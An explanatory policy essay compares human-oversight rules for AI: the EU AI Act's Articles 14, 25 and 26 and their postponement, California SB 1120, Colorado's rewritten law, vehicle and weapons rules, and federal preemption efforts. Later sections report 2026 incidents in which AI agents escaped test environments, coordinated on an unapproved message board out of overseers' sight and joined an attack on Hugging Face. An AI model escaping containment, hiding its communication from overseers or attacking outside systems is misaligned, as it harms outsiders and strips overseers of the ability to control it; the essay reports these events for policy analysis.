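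The software company can't warn recruiters about the tool's weaknesses unless it knows the model's weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's developer promises the information and technical access that the software company needs. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. A small company that downloads a model probably couldn't get the developer to sign an agreement. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the broader point that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act suggest.

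The chain also legally becomes a developer if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool. If a manager pastes 300 applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chain may have to do everything that Article 14 requires of a developer. The chatbot's maker then has to help by sharing documentation, known failures and access for testing. But the maker doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

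Laux and Ruschemeier examine another mismatch in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*: the developer must help recruiters stay aware that they may trust the scores too much, but the chain decides how many applications each recruiter checks. A recruiter with 400 applications to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, however good the warning on her screen is. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per application or a share of bad scores that she must catch.

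The guidelines that the Commission has to write on these articles could fill that gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the Commission's choice between checklists, which take few resources but may reveal little, and tests of real oversight, which take many more. AI agents will be even harder to cover because, as CERRE (2025) points out, an agent that does all the hiring for a vacancy one day and orders stock the next does not fit neatly into the Act's categories.

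### What applies now and what the EU postponed

| Duty | Who has it in the example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices | Software company and chain | 2 February 2025 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Software company and chain | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Give companies that build on a model information about its abilities and limits | Model's developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
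| Design the tool for human oversight (Article 14) | Software company | 2 December 2027 |
| Agree in writing on information and access (Article 25) | Software company and model's developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Appoint capable overseers, inform applicants, monitor the tool (Article 26) | Chain | 2 December 2027 |

The last three duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

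Under the same regulation, employers no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI. They only have to take measures that support learning.

The exemption for older tools may matter more than the delay. A high-risk tool on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The software company could launch its tool in November 2027 and still sell the same design to new customers in 2030. A cage ban written this way would let farmers keep installing any cage model that was on sale before the deadline. But public authorities must comply by August 2030, regardless of the tool's age.

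AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long in practice. How long it lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change.

Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. A supermarket chain with €10 billion in sales would risk a fine of up to €300 million, and a small software company with €5 million in sales would risk up to €150,000. The 2026 amendment extended these fines to firms that break Article 25's duties to cooperate and to sign agreements.

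### California's rule on health insurance denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, a 2024 law in force since January 2025, is much narrower. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issue may do that, and only after considering the patient's history and circumstances. State regulators can inspect the tools and fine health plans, and a willful violation can be a crime.

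The law sets no minimum time for the physician's review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A regulator could argue that a doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but would first need the insurer's time records. No one seems to have published figures on how carefully doctors have reviewed denials since the law took effect.

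### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new version drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If software materially influences a decision against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. These requirements describe a reviewer's work more closely than Article 14 does.

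But a company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose the supermarket chain rejects 20,000 applicants a year in Colorado and 5% of them ask for a review. At 15 minutes each and $30 an hour, the 1,000 reviews would cost $7,500, and a large chain would struggle to argue that this is unreasonable. A small landlord might have a better case for refusing reviews. The attorney general has to write rules that may settle such questions.

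The law has wide exemptions. Its main duties don't apply to most health insurers and hospitals, except when they act as employers. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* points out that the law also exempts tools used "solely to summarize" or organize information for human review. The software company could therefore replace its scores with written summaries, although a summary that omits an applicant's best job can hurt her chances as much as a low score.

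Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which courts can impose a penalty of up to $20,000. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would take 40% of one employee's time. From 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the state brought and how many companies got time to fix a problem, but those figures won't show whether reviewers catch mistakes.

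### Human operators for vehicles and weapons

California requires companies to have a permit to test self-driving cars, and the permit requires human oversight: a trained driver who can take over or, if the car is empty, a remote operator in contact with it. In October 2023, the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service.

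But having a driver in the seat doesn't guarantee oversight. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was streaming a television show. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The case fits Green's warning that the human overseer ends up with the blame.

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department enforces this rule on itself and can waive the review for an urgent military need. Outsiders can't penalize violations and have little evidence of whether the department complies.

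### Disclosure rules, duties on use and conditions for selling

These laws fall into three groups: disclosure rules; duties on use, which govern how a firm operates a system; and market-access conditions, which keep a product off the market until it meets a standard.

| Law | Kind of rule | Penalty | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Market-access condition | Up to €15 million or 3% of sales | None yet |
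| AI Act, Article 25 | Disclosure between firms | The same | None yet |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Duty on use | The same | None yet |
| California SB 1120 | Duty on use | Fines, and prosecution for willful violations | No published figures on the quality of review |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclosure rule with a limited duty on use | Up to $20,000 per violation | None yet |
| California vehicle permits | Market-access condition | Loss of the permit | Crash reports and the Cruise suspension |
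| Pentagon directive | Duty on use | None from outside | Very little in public |

Article 14 most resembles Proposition 12. A Texan company can't sell its hiring tool in Germany unless the tool is designed to allow human oversight, just as an Iowan farmer can't sell caged eggs in Los Angeles. The Act also applies to a deployer abroad if it uses the system's output in the EU, so the supermarket chain couldn't avoid the Act by moving its recruiters to Turkey. California's first cage law didn't stop producers in other states from selling caged eggs in California. But Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system is much vaguer than a requirement of one square foot of floor per hen.

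Colorado's notices are closer to section 1502, the conflict minerals rule, because an employer can disclose that software helped to reject an applicant and keep using the software. They improve on the minerals rule by going to the rejected applicant, who has a reason to act on the notice, while few readers of a company's minerals report have a personal stake in it. California's SB 53 also starts from disclosure, but developers must then follow the safety policies they publish.

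Article 25 works much like the questionnaires about minerals that manufacturers send to their suppliers. It has the same limitation, because the software company depends on what the model's developer is willing and able to reveal. The threat of a fine should help, but a developer can't disclose a weakness it hasn't found.

SB 1120 and Article 26 resemble neither law. They regulate the firm that makes the decision, wherever it got the software.

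### The Commission's first investigations

The Commission can act against the largest developers before 2027 because the Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. If OpenAI's 2026 sales reached the $30 billion it hoped for, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

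OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be the first targets. Both disclosed in the summer that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks hit any organization based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent these requests and was assessing the replies.

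The companies may have a defense, because both incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers disputed the Act's reach on this point in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to do this. The Commission would have an easier case if the models involved, or closely related models, were already on sale in Europe.

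A broad reading of the exemption would leave a serious gap, because the AI Act would do little to regulate how a developer contains a model before release, even though an agent that escapes at that stage can harm outsiders. Proposition 12, by contrast, covers how a hen lives before anyone sells her eggs.

The Commission could also settle with a company that offers to improve its safeguards. It can make the offer binding and may fine the company for not complying. That would make a voluntary promise like those from Seoul more like the Bangladesh Accord, with a regulator in place of the unions.

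A German authority would probably supervise the hiring tool instead. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, supervises AI systems directly when one corporate group makes both the model and the system, but not when an unrelated company builds on the model.

### Whether the 2026 incidents have led to new laws

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the clearest candidate for a disaster that could spur AI standards as the Rana Plaza factory collapse spurred labor standards. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. People had built the test and could in principle have stopped it, but they did not notice in time.

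Forty clothing brands signed the Accord three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, and Bangladesh's parliament amended its labor law within three months. More than four months after the break-in, neither Congress nor the EU had passed a law in response. The main change to European oversight rules that July was the postponement, which negotiators had agreed on in May.

Governments have mostly used existing laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A win could set a standard of care that other developers would have to take seriously. But the court would be judging one company's past conduct, and a settlement might leave the standard as vague as the Accord's duty to make repairs "financially feasible".

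Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal addresses the July failure as directly as the Accord's inspections addressed building collapse. A more direct law would require developers to keep agents under test away from outside systems and to have someone on duty who can stop them.

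Several differences from 2013 could explain the slower response. The break-in killed nobody, its immediate victim was a technology company, and no organization like the garment unions had a contract ready that two companies had already signed. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because brands can sign a contract much faster than Congress can pass a bill. The conflict minerals rule took about a year to go from Senate bill to final law, so it is too early to conclude that the incidents will have no effect. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

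### Attempts to override state laws

While Congress debates its own rules, some of its members and the White House have tried to stop states from setting theirs. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Forty attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy group, although Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

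President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In his ruling on California's egg laws, Judge Scarsi held that the federal government suffers no injury merely because a state law conflicts with a federal one. If other judges agree, the administration will have trouble bringing such cases.

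A company that has to obey a state AI law can challenge it in court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's original law and that a federal court temporarily blocked it on 27 April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Goodwin lists the administration's push for preemption as one of the pressures behind the rewrite. Colorado thus gave up its impact assessments even though Congress had not preempted the law and no court had finally decided the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's challenge could still delay the new law.

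Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would override some state laws. Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says that outside evaluators would need no license and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

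### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule have a reasonable argument about cost. If thirty states defined "human review" in thirty ways, the software company would have to build several versions of its hiring tool or apply the strictest definition everywhere. A large developer can pay lawyers to help it comply, but a company with ten employees may give up on selling in some states. If companies apply the strictest definition everywhere, people in Ohio live under a rule that Californians chose, and pork producers make the same objection to Proposition 12. The federal government also has intelligence agencies that can judge whether a model would be dangerous if an enemy had it, and no state has anything comparable.

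The main objection to preemption is that Congress has no general rule on AI oversight to replace the state laws. Without one, preemption would leave patients covered by SB 1120 and job applicants in Colorado with less protection than they have now. States can also try different approaches, and Congress could learn from them which definition of review works.

A federal AI law in the United States could set a minimum and let states require more, although companies would then lose much of the uniformity they want. The EU's AI Act already lets member countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and lets them encourage union contracts that do the same (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

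The argument for uniformity is strongest for the training and testing of models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and an escaped agent can cross state lines. It is much weaker for decisions about a patient or a job applicant, which happen in a particular state, usually under insurance and employment laws that already vary by state. Congress could set one standard for how developers test and contain their models and still let California require that a doctor decide whether a patient gets care.
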